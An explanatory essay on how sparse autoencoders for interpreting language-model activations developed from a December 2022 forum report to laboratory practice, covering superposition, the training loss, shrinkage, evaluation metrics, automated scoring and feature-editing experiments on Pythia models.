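# How sparse autoencoders went from forum posts to AI laboratory practice, and what that shows about small research groups

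## Superposition, sparse autoencoders and the question about small groups

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can understand. Each layer of a language model turns its input into a list of numbers, called an activation, and the individual numbers seldom have a clear meaning. The autoencoder rewrites the list as a sum of a few entries from a long catalogue it has learned. Many of those entries correspond to something recognisable, such as Arabic text or apostrophes. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to reverse-engineer how trained networks produce their outputs.

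In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, all then at the start-up Conjecture, posted preliminary results with sparse autoencoders on an online forum. Volunteers and researchers affiliated with nonprofits applied the method to language models during 2023. Anthropic published a detailed study that October, and by mid-2024 Google DeepMind and OpenAI were training their own sparse autoencoders.

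Did outside researchers lead the large laboratories to this method, and if so, what follows about small groups? Outside researchers here are people who did not work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind when they did the research. Leading, or setting an agenda, means causing others to take up a problem or method that they would otherwise have taken up later or not at all. This is harder to show than publishing first, because a laboratory may already have been working on the same idea.

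One explanation is that the Conjecture report showed that the method works, and the laboratories followed. Another is that Anthropic deserves the credit, because its September 2022 paper on small artificial networks had already described the problem and named this family of solutions. It is also possible that neither led, since both took sparse coding from academic researchers who had developed it long before.

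The participants' own statements give some support to each account. Robert Huben, a member of the 2023 volunteer team, wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that his team and Anthropic both "follow the lead" of the Conjecture report, but that it was unclear how directly the report had inspired Anthropic. Anthropic's study, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), called its approach similar to Sharkey's and described the outside reports as independent investigations prompted by Anthropic's earlier paper. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), Huben's team said that they were building on Sharkey's work and noted its resemblance to an academic paper from 2021.

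Four small organisations recur in this history. The December 2022 report came from Conjecture, which had announced itself as a for-profit company in London backed by venture capital (Conjecture, 2022). EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a chat server for people who wanted to replicate the language model GPT-3 in the open, and became a non-profit research institute in early 2023. MATS is a twelve-week programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, launched under the fiscal sponsorship of the nonprofit Rethink Priorities (Apollo Research, 2023) and has since become a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose (Apollo Research, 2026). The group that launched Apollo included all three people who wrote the Conjecture report (Hobbhahn, beren and colleagues, 2023, *Announcing Apollo Research*),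 and Sharkey also co-wrote the volunteer team's paper.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

A neuron is a single position in a neural network's activation. In some networks, particular neurons respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve in an image, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. This makes it hard to interpret a network one neuron at a time. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In the small language model they studied, one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A researcher who sees that neuron fire cannot tell which of the four caused it.

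The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and the hypothesis takes each feature to be a direction in the space of possible activations. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points out that the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network that uses such directions can therefore store far more features than it has neurons. The features cannot then each have their own neuron, so any single neuron takes part in many of them.

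Superposition causes interference. When two directions are not quite at right angles, activity along one looks like faint activity along the other. The harm depends on how often features are active together. If most features are absent from most inputs, as Korean text is absent from most English web pages, few are present at any moment to interfere, and the network can filter out the remaining noise. Superposition is therefore worthwhile when features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in small networks with synthetic data, but cautioned that it was very unclear how far the result carried over to real networks.

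Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single neuron that can only be on or off, and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise must guess among three words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. The polysemantic neuron therefore gives better predictions, even though there is no superposition. Anthropic's researchers encountered this problem when they trained networks whose neurons fired very rarely, hoping to make the neurons readable from the start. The neurons remained polysemantic, and the researchers concluded that it was better to leave the network as it was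 and decompose its activations afterwards.

### Why sparsity makes recovery possible

The decomposition depends on sparsity, meaning that only a few features are present at a time. Suppose a layer with 512 neurons holds 4,096 features. Finding how strongly each feature is present means solving 512 equations for 4,096 unknowns, and such a system normally has infinitely many solutions. If only a handful of the 4,096 strengths differ from zero, however, almost all of those solutions are ruled out, and often only one remains. Mathematicians call this problem compressed sensing. Its exact form is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient algorithm for every case, but approximations often work well.

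An interpretability researcher faces a harder version of this problem because the directions are also unknown. The researcher has only the activations, millions or billions of them, and must infer from them both a set of directions and the strength of each direction in each activation. This is called sparse dictionary learning, and researchers have studied it since the 1990s. The set of learned directions is the dictionary.

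### The equations

Write x for an activation, dᵢ for the directions in the dictionary, each of length 1, and fᵢ(x) for the strength of feature i in x. The aim is to find directions and strengths such that

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where b is a fixed offset, the strengths are never negative, and most of them are zero for any given x. The dictionary has more directions than x has entries. The ratio between the two is the expansion factor, which Bricken and colleagues varied from 1 to 256.

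A sparse autoencoder computes the strengths in one step, with an encoder:

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is a matrix of learned weights, c is a list of learned thresholds, and ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths:

x̂ = b + D f(x)

The columns of the matrix D are the directions dᵢ, so once training is over, the dictionary can be read straight off the decoder. Training adjusts W, D, b and c so as to make the following loss small, on average, over a large collection of activations:

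L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ(x)|

The squared error on the left penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The term on the right is the L1 penalty, which is the total strength of all active features multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. Researchers would rather penalize the *number* of active features, but that count changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient for training, so they use the sum of strengths instead. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) explains why each direction must have length 1. Without this rule, training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without making the code any sparser.

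The outside team and Anthropic used the same loss, but their networks differed in details. Cunningham and colleagues reused the encoder weights as the decoder and had no offset b, whereas Bricken and colleagues learned the two matrices separately. The shared loss is weak evidence that one group copied the other. *Position* (2025), a position paper on the method, traces the autoencoder with an L1 penalty to 2011 work on images by Coates and Ng, where anyone looking for a simple form of dictionary learning could have found it.

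Bricken and colleagues tried several of the stronger classical algorithms before choosing the sparse autoencoder, and they give two reasons for the choice. First, a sparse autoencoder scales easily to very large datasets (theirs had 8 billion activations). Second, a more powerful algorithm might find features that are mathematically present in the activations but that the network itself cannot use. An encoder with one matrix and one ReLU is about as powerful as a layer of the language model, so the next layer can probably detect whatever the encoder can.

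The loss measures only accuracy and sparsity, so researchers have to check afterwards whether the resulting directions make sense to a person. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are really made of such features or whether features are just a convenient description. Rajamanoharan and colleagues went further and argued that a faithful, sparse and readable decomposition would be useful even if the superposition hypothesis turned out to be false.

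### Three directions in a plane

A small example shows what the penalty does. Take an activation with only two entries, so that it is a point in a plane, and suppose that the network stores three features in it. According to Elhage and colleagues, the best arrangement for three equally important and equally sparse features is an equilateral triangle, which puts the directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ at 120 degrees to one another:

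d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−½, √3/2), d₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

These three add up to zero, and that is the source of the trouble. Suppose that feature 1 is present with strength 2 and the others are absent. The activation is 2d₁, the point (2, 0). But because d₁ + d₂ + d₃ = 0, one can add any amount t of all three directions without moving the point:

2d₁ = (2 + t)d₁ + t d₂ + t d₃

With t = 1, for instance, the strengths are 3, 1 and 1, and the squared error is the same as with 2, 0 and 0. The L1 penalty differs because it depends on the sum of the strengths, which is 2 + 3t. Since no strength can be negative, this sum is smallest at t = 0, so minimizing the penalty selects the description in which only feature 1 is active.

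The same reasoning applies to every point in the plane. Subtracting the smallest of the three strengths from all of them leaves the point where it was, so each point has a unique description with the lowest total strength, and that description has at most two active features. Whether it is also the true description depends on the network. If the three features had been active at strengths 3, 1 and 1, the activation would still have been (2, 0), and the method would have reported only feature 1, at strength 2. The rarer it is for all three features to be active at once, the more often the method recovers the true description.

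The encoder handles the simple case well if its weights are the three directions themselves, with no thresholds. It measures how far the point (2, 0) extends along each direction and gets 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU turns the two negative readings into zeros, which leaves the correct strengths. With two features active at strength 1 each, say d₁ + d₂, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the encoder picks out the correct pair but at half the proper strength. This kind of error is accepted because the encoder computes everything in a single step.

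### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty has a cost of its own. It charges for strength as well as for the number of active features, so it also pulls down the strengths of features that ought to be active. In the example, let the true strength of feature 1 be 2, set λ to 1, and write x for the strength that the autoencoder assigns. The loss is

(2 − x)² + x

The correct answer, x = 2, gives a loss of 2. At x = 1.5 the squared error rises to 0.25, but the penalty falls to 1.5, so the total is 1.75, the lowest possible. Even a perfectly trained autoencoder will therefore give 1.5. This systematic underestimate is called shrinkage, or feature suppression.

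Wright and Sharkey (2024) worked out the general rule in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, a MATS project. In one dimension, with an L1 penalty of weight λ, a feature of true strength g comes out at g − λ/2. The reduction is a constant amount, so weak features lose the largest share of their value. With λ = 1, a feature of strength 2 loses a quarter of its value, one of strength 1 loses half, and one of strength 0.5 vanishes from the dictionary's output. Statisticians know the same effect as "shrinkage" from the Lasso, a form of regression that also uses an L1 penalty.

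Wright and Sharkey then measured shrinkage in Pythia-70M, a small open language model with six layers. In every layer but the last, the reconstructed activations had on average less than 90% of the length of the originals. Under the rule, shrinkage should not depend on how often a feature is active, but they found that frequent features shrank more.

The errors affect the model's behaviour. Wright and Sharkey cite a test by Cunningham and colleagues that replaced the real activations at one layer of Pythia-70M with reconstructions. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40. In their own autoencoders, Wright and Sharkey retrained the decoder and a scaling factor for each feature without the penalty, which removed about 24% of the added perplexity. Most of the damage must then have other sources. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found evidence for one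 of them: the penalty distorts the directions an autoencoder learns as well as the strengths, and rescaling the strengths does not correct the directions.

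## The case that outside researchers led with their December 2022 report

On 13 December 2022 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge posted *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, ten months before Anthropic published its study of the same method. Anthropic had described superposition in a paper that September, but it was unclear how hard superposition would be to undo. Mathematicians had many algorithms for sparse dictionary learning, some elaborate and slow. The three authors showed that one of the simplest, an autoencoder with a single hidden layer and an L1 penalty, recovers the true features from artificial data. Neither they nor a couple of other researchers they knew who were working on the problem had taken this for granted.

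The strongest version of the case is that this result turned a problem people were discussing into an experiment a small team could run. Anyone who believed the result could skip the search for a clever algorithm. The researchers said they posted their unfinished work mainly so that others could skip that search and start extracting features as early as possible. The people they thanked for comments included Trenton Bricken, who was later first author on Anthropic's study.

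Sharkey's reputation fits this account. The host of the podcast AXRP introduced him in *41* (2025) as best known for his early work on sparse autoencoders. Being early does not show that the report led others, however, and an Anthropic employee replied under the post that the company was already working on very similar things. The report also established a good deal for artificial data but very little for language models, which limits how far it could have led anyone.

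### Artificial data with a known answer

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so nobody can check directly whether an autoencoder has found them. The researchers therefore built fake activations out of features they had chosen themselves. They used 512 features, each a random direction in a space of 256 dimensions. Each fake activation was the sum of five of these features on average, each at a random strength between 0 and 1.

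Some real features are more common than others, and some tend to appear together. To imitate this, the researchers drew a sample from a multivariate normal distribution with random correlations and converted each of its 512 entries into a probability. They made these probabilities fall off exponentially from the first feature to the last, then rescaled them so that the average number of active features stayed at five. They then used each probability to decide at random whether its feature was present.

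A reader pointed out in the comments that this procedure correlates the *probabilities* of the features, and that once these are fixed, each feature switches on independently of the others. Sharkey agreed. So unless the probabilities are redrawn for each data point, the features do not tend to occur together in the data the way features for French text and French place names would.

### The autoencoder and the measure of recovery

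The autoencoder was close to the one described earlier, with separate encoder and decoder weights, directions of length 1 and no offset b. In most of the experiments on artificial data its dictionary had 512 directions, the same as the true number. The loss differed in one detail:

L(x) = (1/n) ‖x − x̂‖² + (α/J) Σ |fᵢ(x)|

Here n is the number of entries in an activation, J is the number of directions in the dictionary, and α is the penalty coefficient. Dividing by J caused problems later.

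Training with this loss gives the autoencoder no information about the true features. Nor does a low loss prove that it has found them, because with too small a penalty an autoencoder can rebuild the activations accurately from the wrong directions. The authors needed a separate score, and they used the mean max cosine similarity, or MMCS. The cosine similarity of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them: 1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With G true directions t₁, …, t_G and learned directions d₁, …, d_J, the score is

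MMCS = (1/G) Σ_g max_j cos(dⱼ, t_g)

The score is the average of each true feature's similarity to its closest learned direction. A score of 1 means the dictionary contains every true feature. The order of the learned directions doesn't affect the score, which is necessary because an autoencoder may learn the right features in any order.

If the true features are the three directions at 120 degrees from the earlier example, a dictionary that contains d₁, d₂ and a second copy of d₁ scores 1 for each of the first two features. Its best match for d₃ is 120 degrees away, with a cosine of −½, so the MMCS is (1 + 1 − ½)/3, or 0.5. MMCS measures only how well the dictionary covers the true features, so a dictionary with all three directions and a hundred useless ones scores a perfect 1. A random dictionary also scores above zero, because with 512 random directions in 256 dimensions, the best match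 for any given feature has a cosine of about 0.2 by chance.

The authors acknowledged that MMCS overlooks redundant copies of a feature and said they would look for a better measure. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests sparse autoencoders on synthetic data, pairs each learned direction with at most one true feature and separately measures what share of the learned directions track distinct features. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) still uses MMCS, citing the Conjecture report, on a language model built so that its true directions are known.

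### What the autoencoder recovered

With a dictionary of the right size, the autoencoder recovered the true features for values of α from about 0.03 to about 0.3. Below that range too many directions were active, and above it too few. In the earlier loss, which adds λ times the total strength to the squared error without dividing that error by anything, the range corresponds to a λ between 0.015 and 0.15. By Wright and Sharkey's rule for shrinkage, a feature's strength would then shrink by at most 0.075, which is small compared with an average strength of 0.5.

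The size of the dictionary mattered even less, as long as it was large enough. Dictionaries with one to eight times the true number of features recovered almost all of them, and the MMCS fell only slowly as the dictionary grew. This was encouraging because researchers studying a real network do not know how many features to look for, so they have to err on the large side.

The researchers also tried combining the L1 penalty with denoising, in which an autoencoder learns to rebuild activations from versions with random noise added. They hoped that a little noise would widen the range of penalties that work. These autoencoders also recovered the features, but the noise had little effect on that range. The right amount of noise was harder to find than the right penalty, and the scores were usually very slightly worse. They left noise out of their other experiments.

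The finding is solid for data of this kind, because others soon confirmed it. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so volunteers wrote their own, reproduced the main plots and published the code with *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* (2023). They noted that Bricken, by then at Anthropic, and Adam Shai had also replicated the experiment.

### Choosing the settings without knowing the features

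MMCS can't be calculated for a real network, because there are no known features to compare with. The researchers proposed three substitutes and used the artificial data to test whether each would have identified the settings they knew were right.

One substitute is to count dead units, meaning hidden units that stayed at zero for the last 500 training batches. Dead units almost never appeared while the dictionary was no larger than the true number of features, presumably because every unit had something useful to represent. They appeared when the dictionary or the penalty became too large. The largest dictionary without dead units, at the largest penalty that produced none (α = 0.177, well inside the good range), had exactly the right size. A researcher could therefore enlarge the dictionary until dead units begin to appear.

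Another method is to look for flat stretches in the loss, which the authors called loss stickiness. As they raised the penalty, the reconstruction error stayed roughly constant for a while and then jumped. The penalty term also had a flat stretch before it fell to zero, and where the two stretches overlapped, the MMCS was high. A likely reason is that once the autoencoder has found the true features, it can't describe the data more sparsely without losing accuracy, so a slightly higher penalty changes little until the penalty is high enough to make the autoencoder drop features. The method worked better for choosing the penalty than for choosing the dictionary size. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge marked it as deprecated in *Minor sparse coding update* (2023), a set of slides on their next experiments.

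The last substitute is agreement between dictionaries of different sizes. Two autoencoders that learn the same directions have probably both learned the true ones, because they could have learned many wrong dictionaries but only one right one. The authors computed the MMCS with the smaller dictionary in place of the true features. If the smaller dictionary has the right size, each of its directions should have a near-perfect match in the larger one. If it is too small, it should have merged some features that the larger dictionary keeps apart. If it is too large, its spare units should have no counterpart in the larger one. Agreement should be highest when the smaller dictionary has the right size, and the authors reported that it was.

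Huben read the same plot differently. In *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"* (2023), he observed that agreement was high over a wide range of settings and seemed to be highest for a dictionary with only half the true number of features. He suggested that a small dictionary learns the most common features and leaves out the rest, rather than merging features. All of its directions would then also appear in the larger dictionary. If Huben is right, high agreement is evidence that the directions in a dictionary are genuine, but it does not show that the dictionary is complete, which is what the authors wanted to know. Researchers kept using the comparison because they had nothing better. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) describes a larger learned dictionary as a common substitute for the true one when researchers apply MMCS to language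 models.

### Inconclusive results on a language model

The researchers then trained their own language model, with 31 million parameters and six layers, on text from Wikipedia. They collected about 15 million activations from its MLP layers, the blocks of neurons inside each layer of the model, and trained autoencoders on them. If the artificial data were a good imitation, the three substitutes should have produced similar plots here, but they did not. The researchers said they could not tell whether they had found the right settings.

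The authors took the second layer's results as typical. No units died there, even in the largest dictionary, which had 102,400 directions. By the rule from the artificial data, this meant the dictionary was still too small and the layer held more than 100,000 features. The model's residual stream, the running state that its layers pass along and add to, has only 256 dimensions, so there would be over 400 features per dimension. The authors thought this was possible in principle, noting that the model's vocabulary alone had about 50,000 entries, but they told readers to take the result "with a very heavy pinch of salt".

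The caution was justified, because units can also stay alive when training stops too early for the penalty to kill them. The appendix contained a hint of this. In the model's first layer, dead units did appear in dictionaries of around 10,240 directions, and the researchers suspected that the larger dictionaries might also have had them after longer training.

The other two substitutes gave no usable estimate. The loss dropped sharply at around 1,000 directions and was flat at around 32,000, but it had no clear peak. Agreement between dictionaries never rose above about 0.4, so autoencoders of different sizes were often learning quite different directions. The authors suggested that the dictionaries might have been too small, the training too short, or the superposition in the artificial data too limited. They also listed more fundamental possibilities. Real activations might contain noise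 that no dictionary can describe, or a feature might be a spread of nearby directions instead of a single one, in which case there would be no exact answer to recover.

If the count of 100,000 was even roughly right, the method would be very expensive. An autoencoder with 102,400 directions has over 50 million weights even if each activation is only 256 numbers long. The whole language model has only 31 million parameters, and the autoencoder covers just one of its six layers. The authors warned that applying the method to the largest models might cost more than training them. They found it "increasingly attractive" to build models without superposition, an alternative that Anthropic had suggested in its September paper.

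The strongest version of the case that outside researchers led is weakened by the fact that they did not urge the field to adopt sparse autoencoders for large models. The researchers expected that a modest effort would solve the remaining problems on small models, but they doubted that the method would ever be practical for the models that mattered most. A laboratory that took their advice literally might well have funded other work. They gave other researchers a convincing demonstration on artificial data, a way of scoring it and a list of things to try next.

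### Objections and admitted flaws

Much of the criticism under the post concerned the artificial data. Several readers thought that twice as many features as dimensions was too easy a test, and the arithmetic supports them. Two random directions in 256 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 1/16. Suppose one measures a feature's strength by how far the activation extends along its direction, as the encoder did in the example with three directions. With five other features active, an absent feature would then typically give a false reading of about 0.08, which is easy to distinguish from a real feature's average strength of 0.5. Sharkey accepted that strong interference was the right case to study and that its absence probably explained much of the mismatch with the language model. In their next experiments, the authors used eight times as many features as dimensions.

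Readers also asked why all the features had the same range of strengths, and Sharkey replied that there was no principled reason. They suggested running the method on data without sparse features, such as a dozen clusters of points, to see whether it would "find" features that were not there. Sharkey said he would be curious to see the result. The report had no such control, so although it showed that the method finds features when they exist, it did not rule out that the method also produces false ones.

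Another question was why the authors had placed the features by hand instead of letting a small network learn its own arrangement. Sharkey answered that random directions in so many dimensions come close to what a network would learn, but he became less confident in the artificial data after reading comments by Tom Lieberum and Ryan Greenblatt. Later work gave some support to the concern. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024), the autoencoders learned combinations of features instead of the true ones, whatever the penalty or learning rate. However, the features were present about half the time, which violated the method's assumption that features are sparse. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports failures on synthetic data with known features.

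The clearest mistake was dividing the penalty by J, the number of directions in the dictionary. The researchers had found that larger dictionaries needed larger penalties, so the good settings formed a diagonal band when plotted. They took this for a real property of the method and concluded that both settings had to be searched at once. Charlie Steiner objected in the comments that adding useless directions to a dictionary should not change the point at which the penalty becomes too high, and asked whether the code was scaling the loss by the number of dimensions. The code did something very similar. It multiplied each unit of strength by α/J, so doubling the dictionary size halved the weight, and α had to double to compensate. Sharkey confirmed that the code averaged the penalty over the dictionary but defended this as the more practical choice.

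Six months later the volunteers removed the division, as they describe in *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* (2023). The diagonal disappeared, and a single value of α worked for a broad range of dictionary sizes. Sharkey later called the division "pretty silly" and said it had made good settings harder to find than necessary. The error did not undermine the recovery result, since a researcher could compensate by raising α, but it made the method look more awkward than it is.

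Sharkey also came to believe that the autoencoders for the language model were badly undertrained. The volunteers found that longer training did raise the agreement between dictionaries in their own, much smaller model, but so slowly that they could not tell whether it would ever become complete. They learned more by looking at the individual similarities behind the average, as one reader of the original post had proposed. Some directions had a nearly identical partner in the larger dictionary, while the rest matched no better than random directions would. As the dictionary grew, the number of well-matched directions rose, but the number of unmatched ones rose faster, which lowered the average. A low MMCS like the one in the Conjecture report can therefore occur even when autoencoders consistently find a sizeable set of features.

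Sharkey also regretted publishing the figure of 100,000 features. He had included warnings with it, but he got the impression that many people read too much into it, and thought it would have been better to leave out the number or all the language-model results. In a follow-up in early 2023, the researchers used a much smaller model, with a residual stream only 16 numbers wide, and very tentatively estimated that one layer had 512 to 1,024 features. That is 32 to 64 features per dimension of the residual stream, compared with the 400 that had made the method look impractical.

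## How outside researchers made the method work on language models in 2023

At the end of 2022, sparse autoencoders worked on artificial data, but nobody could tell whether they worked on a language model. Over the next nine months, outside researchers provided evidence that the Conjecture report lacked. They showed that the learned directions in a real model were easier to describe than neurons or the output of older methods, at least in the model's earlier layers, and that changing those directions changed the model's predictions in ways that made sense.

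### A model small enough to inspect

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge took the first step themselves in January and February 2023 by working on a smaller problem. They collected activations from the 64-neuron third MLP layer of the tiny model with a 16-number residual stream. Sharkey (2023) released the results on 30 April in *A small update to the Sparse Coding interim research report*. The plots for real activations and for the new, harder artificial data now looked much more alike.

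They also read the passages that activated individual features. One feature responded to the full stop after "Mr", "Mrs" or "Dr", and another to commas after numbers. They labelled a subset and estimated that about 600 features were easy to label, in a layer with only 64 neurons. But Sharkey and colleagues marked six of the 31 randomly sampled labels in their slides as polysemantic or possibly so, and several others combine unrelated things, such as the word "parking" and the fragment "Im".

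Nobody had yet inspected the neurons in the same way, so these labels could not show that the dictionary was an improvement. The researchers listed that comparison among their next steps, along with larger models, automated labelling and edits to individual features. Cunningham and colleagues did all of these in their September paper, which built openly on the Conjecture report. The report therefore set an agenda for the volunteers, whatever its effect on the laboratories.

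### Starting again with open code

Two volunteers, Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs, rewrote Conjecture's proprietary code, and Sharkey answered their questions. After repeating the experiment on artificial data, they trained a small transformer with six layers, a residual stream 32 numbers wide and 128 neurons in each MLP layer. Training took about nine hours on four consumer graphics cards.

In the second layer, most of the 512 directions in one dictionary almost exactly matched directions in larger dictionaries, so far more directions recurred than the layer has neurons. By Cunningham and Riggs's measure, each recurring direction drew on about 85 of the 128 neurons, slightly more than a random direction does, so nobody could have found these features by inspecting neurons one at a time. By contrast, some accounts of superposition predict that each direction involves only a few neurons,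 because a neuron can then filter out interference.

The passages that activated the features most strongly often had a clear theme, such as letters used as variables in equations. The two researchers said they could not conclude anything significant without a systematic comparison. They planned to use an automated scoring procedure that OpenAI researchers had developed for neurons. It cost about 20 cents per query, and they publicly asked for a few thousand dollars. OpenAI later gave the team model credits, and the cloud company CoreWeave gave EleutherAI the computing resources.

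### First features in a public model

Riggs then applied the method to EleutherAI's Pythia-70M and described the results in *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*. He trained two dictionaries separately on one MLP layer of 2,048 neurons and looked for directions that appeared in both. He expected the layer to hold 8,000 to 16,000 learnable features in all.

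Riggs's main example was a feature for the dollar sign that opens a formula in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. Looking only at the strongest activations can make a feature seem more specific than it is, so he sampled the whole range. A dollar sign from a phrase about a $100 billion tariff barely activated the feature. He then placed every token in the model's vocabulary, one at a time, before the text "for all $". Only 97 lowered the activation, and those that lowered it most had to do with money. When he removed the feature from the layer's activations, only the predictions for LaTeX text appeared to change.

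This is good evidence for one feature. Riggs acknowledged that he might have picked a flattering case, and he spent two minutes checking each of about 70 of the best-matched features. Poorly matched features tended to look more polysemantic, and most were dead, activating fewer than ten times in 500,000 tokens.

### Scoring features automatically

Cunningham replaced this kind of judgement with an automated interpretability score, calculated using OpenAI's procedure. GPT-4 reads five text fragments that strongly activate a feature, along with the activation on each token, and writes a description of the feature. GPT-3.5 then uses only this description to predict the activations on ten other fragments, five that strongly activate the feature and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the description is useless.

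*AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* reported the first scores in the summer of 2023. In an MLP layer of Pythia-70M, the learned features scored higher than both neurons and random directions. A low score could result from a narrow description rather than a muddled feature. GPT-4 described one feature as the dollar sign in financial data, and that description scored 0.38. The feature also responded to pound and euro signs, so a broader description would probably have scored higher.

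In the residual stream, the learned features scored no better than the stream's individual positions, which the team had not expected to mean anything. This happened because the team scored strong and random fragments together. If a position's activation varies between 7 and 9 in passages full of numbers and between 0 and 2 everywhere else, the description "numbers" lets GPT-3.5 predict a high value for every token in those passages and a low value for every other token. Its predictions correlate with the actual activations at about 0.97, although the description explains none of the variation within a passage. When the team scored strong and random fragments separately, the learned features did better than the positions on both.

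### The September 2023 paper

The paper extended the comparison to every layer of Pythia-70M and added experiments on Pythia-410M, a larger model of the same family. It dealt mainly with the residual stream, which is 512 numbers wide in the first model and 1,024 in the second. The encoder reused the decoder's directions, an arrangement called tied weights:

f(x) = ReLU(Dᵀx + c),  x̂ = D f(x)

where Dᵀ is the decoder matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. The encoder in the example with three directions in a plane was of this kind. The researchers expected a feature's detecting and defining directions to be nearly the same, and tying them halves the memory required. It did not hurt performance on the residual stream, though they saw some loss on MLP layers.

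A training run used 5 to 50 million activations and finished in under an hour on one data-centre graphics card. The 2022 report had warned that training might need far more computing power, largely because it allowed for a much larger dictionary. For the main comparison, the team used only two directions per dimension, or 1,024 directions with about half a million weights.

The team compared the scores of 150 features from each layer's dictionary with those of 150 from each of four alternatives: individual positions of the residual stream (the equivalent of neurons), random directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds directions at right angles along which the activations vary most, while ICA looks for directions whose readings are as independent of one another as possible. The dictionary features scored far higher in the early layers.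 By layer 4, counting from zero, ICA scored about as high, and in the final layer the dictionary offered almost no improvement over the alternatives.

One possible reason for the low average is that the method works less well in later layers. The researchers also suggested that features there are more complex, and are better described by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them. GPT-4 saw only that text. In support, they studied a final-layer feature that predicts a closing parenthesis, and found which earlier features fed into it by switching them off one at a time. This shows that a late feature can be meaningful, but a single example is not enough to explain the low average.

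Even in the early layers "more interpretable" was a relative claim. To illustrate the method, Cunningham and colleagues listed the first five features of the layer 1 dictionary, whose order is arbitrary:

| GPT-4's description, in brief | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of people's names, especially surnames | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
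| The number 5 and, more weakly, personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The average score is about 0.31. The highest-scoring description is of a feature that looks polysemantic, and the one with a negative score is worse than no prediction at all.

Learned features have a threshold that removes weak readings, which might have given them an unfair advantage, so the team also tested PCA and ICA with only the few strongest directions active at a time. This closed only a small part of the gap. The team also repeated the scoring on random fragments alone, because their earlier work had shown that the mixed score can mislead. All the scores fell, but the dictionary still scored higher, especially in the early layers. The ICA baseline remained somewhat weak because the available software was slow, which limited the team to a fraction of the data used for the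 autoencoders.

A high score is also poor evidence for superposition, because a dictionary can be readable without having more features than the residual stream has dimensions. Dictionaries with fewer directions than dimensions scored about as well as large ones. The comparison also lacked an untrained network as a control. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) later showed that this control matters, since the method also yields interpretable features in transformers with random weights, perhaps because text already has a sparse structure that such networks preserve.

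Another result in the paper suggests that the artificial data had been too simple. With that data, the reconstruction error stayed flat as the penalty rose, then jumped once the penalty passed the right setting. In Pythia-70M, the error grew smoothly as the dictionary became sparser. Cunningham and colleagues took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to decompose the activations.

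### Changing a name inside the model

A readable feature might still play no part in the model's computation. To test this, the researchers used indirect object identification, a task in which the model should complete sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" with "Bob". They wrote a counterfactual version of each sentence with another name, such as Vanessa, in Bob's place, and asked how few features they had to change to make the model answer the original sentence as if it had read the counterfactual.

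They first ran the model on the counterfactual sentence and saved its predictions and the strength of every feature at one layer. Next they ran it on the original sentence, stopped at the same layer, and replaced the strengths of a chosen set of features F with the saved values. At each token, the activation x became

x′ = x + Σ (gⱼ − fⱼ) dⱼ, summed over the features j in F

where fⱼ is the feature's strength in the original sentence and gⱼ its strength in the counterfactual. If, say, a feature for "Bob" had strengths 3 and 0, and one for "Vanessa" had 0 and 4, the edit would subtract 3 units of the first direction and add 4 of the second. The model then finished its computation from the edited activation. The researchers measured how far its predictions were from the saved ones with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

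The researchers used an existing search algorithm to decide which features to change first. It ranks features by how much changing each one brings the output closer to the target, averaged over 50 examples. They ran the same search on PCA directions. At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, getting equally close to the target took fewer and smaller changes with sparse features than with PCA directions. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which suggests the penalty was responsible.

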